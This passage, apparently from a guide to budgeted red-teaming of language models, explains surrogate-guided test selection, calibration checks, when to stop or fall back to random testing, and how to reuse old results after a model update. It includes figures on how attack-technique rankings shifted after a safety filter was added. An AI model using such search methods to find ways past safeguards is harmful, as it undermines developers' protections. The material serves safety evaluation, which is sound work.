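If an earlier model has already answered the prompts in the pool, the tester can rehearse the whole plan before spending any of the budget. A program looks up the stored score whenever the search chooses a prompt, so hundreds of rehearsals cost almost nothing. Rehearsing is the cheapest way to measure the lift and to compare the Gaussian process with a nearest-neighbor rule. The results may not hold for the new model, though, because they come from the earlier one.

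### What to check after each batch

The tester should record the surrogate's predictions before running a batch. Suppose the surrogate gives the 18 chosen prompts an average failure probability of 30%, so about five should fail. If the predictions were right and the prompts independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be only 0.2%. A batch without failures would therefore be good evidence that the kernel or its settings are wrong.

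For graded scores, the tester can also check the 95% intervals against the random controls. After ten batches, about 19 of the 20 controls should fall inside their intervals. If the intervals are accurate, 15 or fewer would fall inside in only about one in 400 campaigns.

Lift is much harder to check. Suppose 9 of the 180 chosen tests fail and 2 of the 120 random ones do. The measured lift is 3, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 29. Average severity gives an earlier signal. After five batches, there are 90 chosen tests and 60 random ones. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference in average severity between the two groups has a standard error of 0.05. A difference of 0.1 or more would suggest the search is working.

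The tester also has to read the failures to remove the judge's false alarms and count the distinct problems. If six of nine failures have the same cause, the developer has at most four problems to fix. When new failures are mostly rewordings of old ones, the tester can raise the diversity penalty or set that group aside.

Pushing for variety, however, lowers the share of tests that find failures. On an image-recognition task, Parashar and colleagues found failures in 24% of tests with their full method and in 30% without the part that seeks out new regions. Without that part, the failures were less spread out, and their coverage score fell from 0.78 to 0.60. Looking only for new regions raised coverage to 0.91 but found failures in 11% of tests.

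### When to stop, and when to return to random testing

The best reason to stop is that the search has already found more distinct problems than the developer can fix before the next version. Otherwise, the tester can compare the price of the next batch with its likely return. A batch of 20 tests costs $400. If a new kind of failure is worth $500 to the developer, the batch is worth running if it should find at least 0.8 new kinds on average. That average is calculated from the predicted probabilities, so the comparison only works while they pass the calibration check.

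Several batches without a new failure are a reason to stop searching, but they don't show that the model is safe. In the AIR-Bench experiment, most of the hidden failures were outside the top-ranked tenth of prompts, and Broadwater and Broadwater say that a low score does not establish safety.

The tester should also fix the size of the final random sample in advance. At a failure rate of 2%, a set of 50 random tests has a 36% chance of containing no failures, so a tester who keeps drawing new sets until one has none would need fewer than three sets on average.

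If the chosen tests are no more severe than the controls after about 100 adaptive tests, the tester should go back to random testing for the rest of the budget. The tester should also do this if calibration checks fail and refitting the kernel doesn't help. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reviews similar problems in ecology and reports that active learning can do no better than random selection when there is little data at the start, when batches are large, or when conditions change. All three are common in red teaming. The review calls a study without a random baseline critically flawed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection of the human preference data used to train language models and found that random selection was hard to improve on.

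If the lift has been close to 1, the tester loses little by returning to random testing, since the earlier tests found about as many failures as random ones would have. The larger loss comes when the lift is below 1 because the search keeps testing a region that seems likely to produce failures but doesn't. The random controls help the tester notice this.

### What to reuse when the target model changes

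An update can change the target model's behavior on any prompt, even if the developer meant to change only one thing. Old scores are therefore not measurements of the new model, but they can still inform its prior. Kernel settings and a tuned encoder are probably the safest to reuse, because they describe which prompts tend to fail together and not how often they fail. Old scores can also set the prior mean:

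prior mean for x = new average + β × (old score of x − old average)

where β is the covariance between old and new scores divided by the variance of the old ones. Suppose the average score has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and a prompt scored 0.9 on the old model. With a correlation of 0.8 between old and new scores, its prior mean is 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.18. With a correlation of 0.15, the prior mean is about 0.2 and the standard deviation is still almost 0.3, so the old score hardly matters.

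Parashar and colleagues use nearly the same weight to combine a cheap simulator with an expensive target system. On the image-recognition task, where the correlation between the two was about 0.5, adding the simulator's results raised the share of tests that found failures from 14–17% to 24%. On the driving task, the correlation was about 0.15 and the gain was small.

To estimate the correlation, the tester can rerun the 50 random prompts that began the old campaign and count them as the first 50 tests of the new one. The estimate will be rough, since a measured correlation of 0.5 from 50 pairs has a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.68. If the developer has trained the new model on those prompts, the model will look safer on them than it is, so the tester needs new prompts.

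The most similar earlier model is often a better guide than all earlier models together. *FailureScope* (2026) took 17 language models and predicted each one's failures from the others' results. Results from the most similar model ranked a failure above a pass 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote among the models. A vote among several similar models ranged from 51% for one model, no better than guessing, to 100% for another. Predictions were worse for older models with few benchmark results. Still, Berrada and colleagues found that Llama 2 models could guide the testing of Gemma 3, a much newer model.

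Reuse becomes dangerous when the tester trusts old passes too much. Suppose the old model was safe on a group of 2,000 prompts in the pool of 10,000, so the new prior gives them low scores with little uncertainty. The update then makes the model fail on 5% of them. The search will probably never choose any of these prompts, and its results will look normal. The 50 fresh random tests have a 39% chance of including at least one of the new failures, and all 120 random tests have a 70% chance. The tester can improve the odds of finding such failures by widening the prior uncertainty after every update, especially on topics that the new training might have affected.

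Old failures can also be misleading. When *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* added the filter to GPT-5.2, the technique that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. Part of the drop from 77% to 19% came from the filter itself, since even the best method reached only 35%. The remaining 16 percentage points or so came from using the outdated order.

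Thompson sampling limited the damage in that experiment by giving the old results little weight. For each technique, 50 old results counted as five, plus a small correction. Suppose a technique caused failures in 80% of past tests, and the new model passes five tests in a row. With the correction, the estimated failure rate starts at 71% and falls to 42% after the five passes. If all 50 old results had counted in full, it would have fallen only from 79% to 72%.

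The tester should rerun known failures separately to check that the fixes worked, which the practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* wanted to know. These reruns should include new wordings, since a developer can fix one prompt without fixing the weakness behind it. The results should stay out of the failure-rate estimate. If only the judge has changed, the tester can rescore the stored responses without running the target model.
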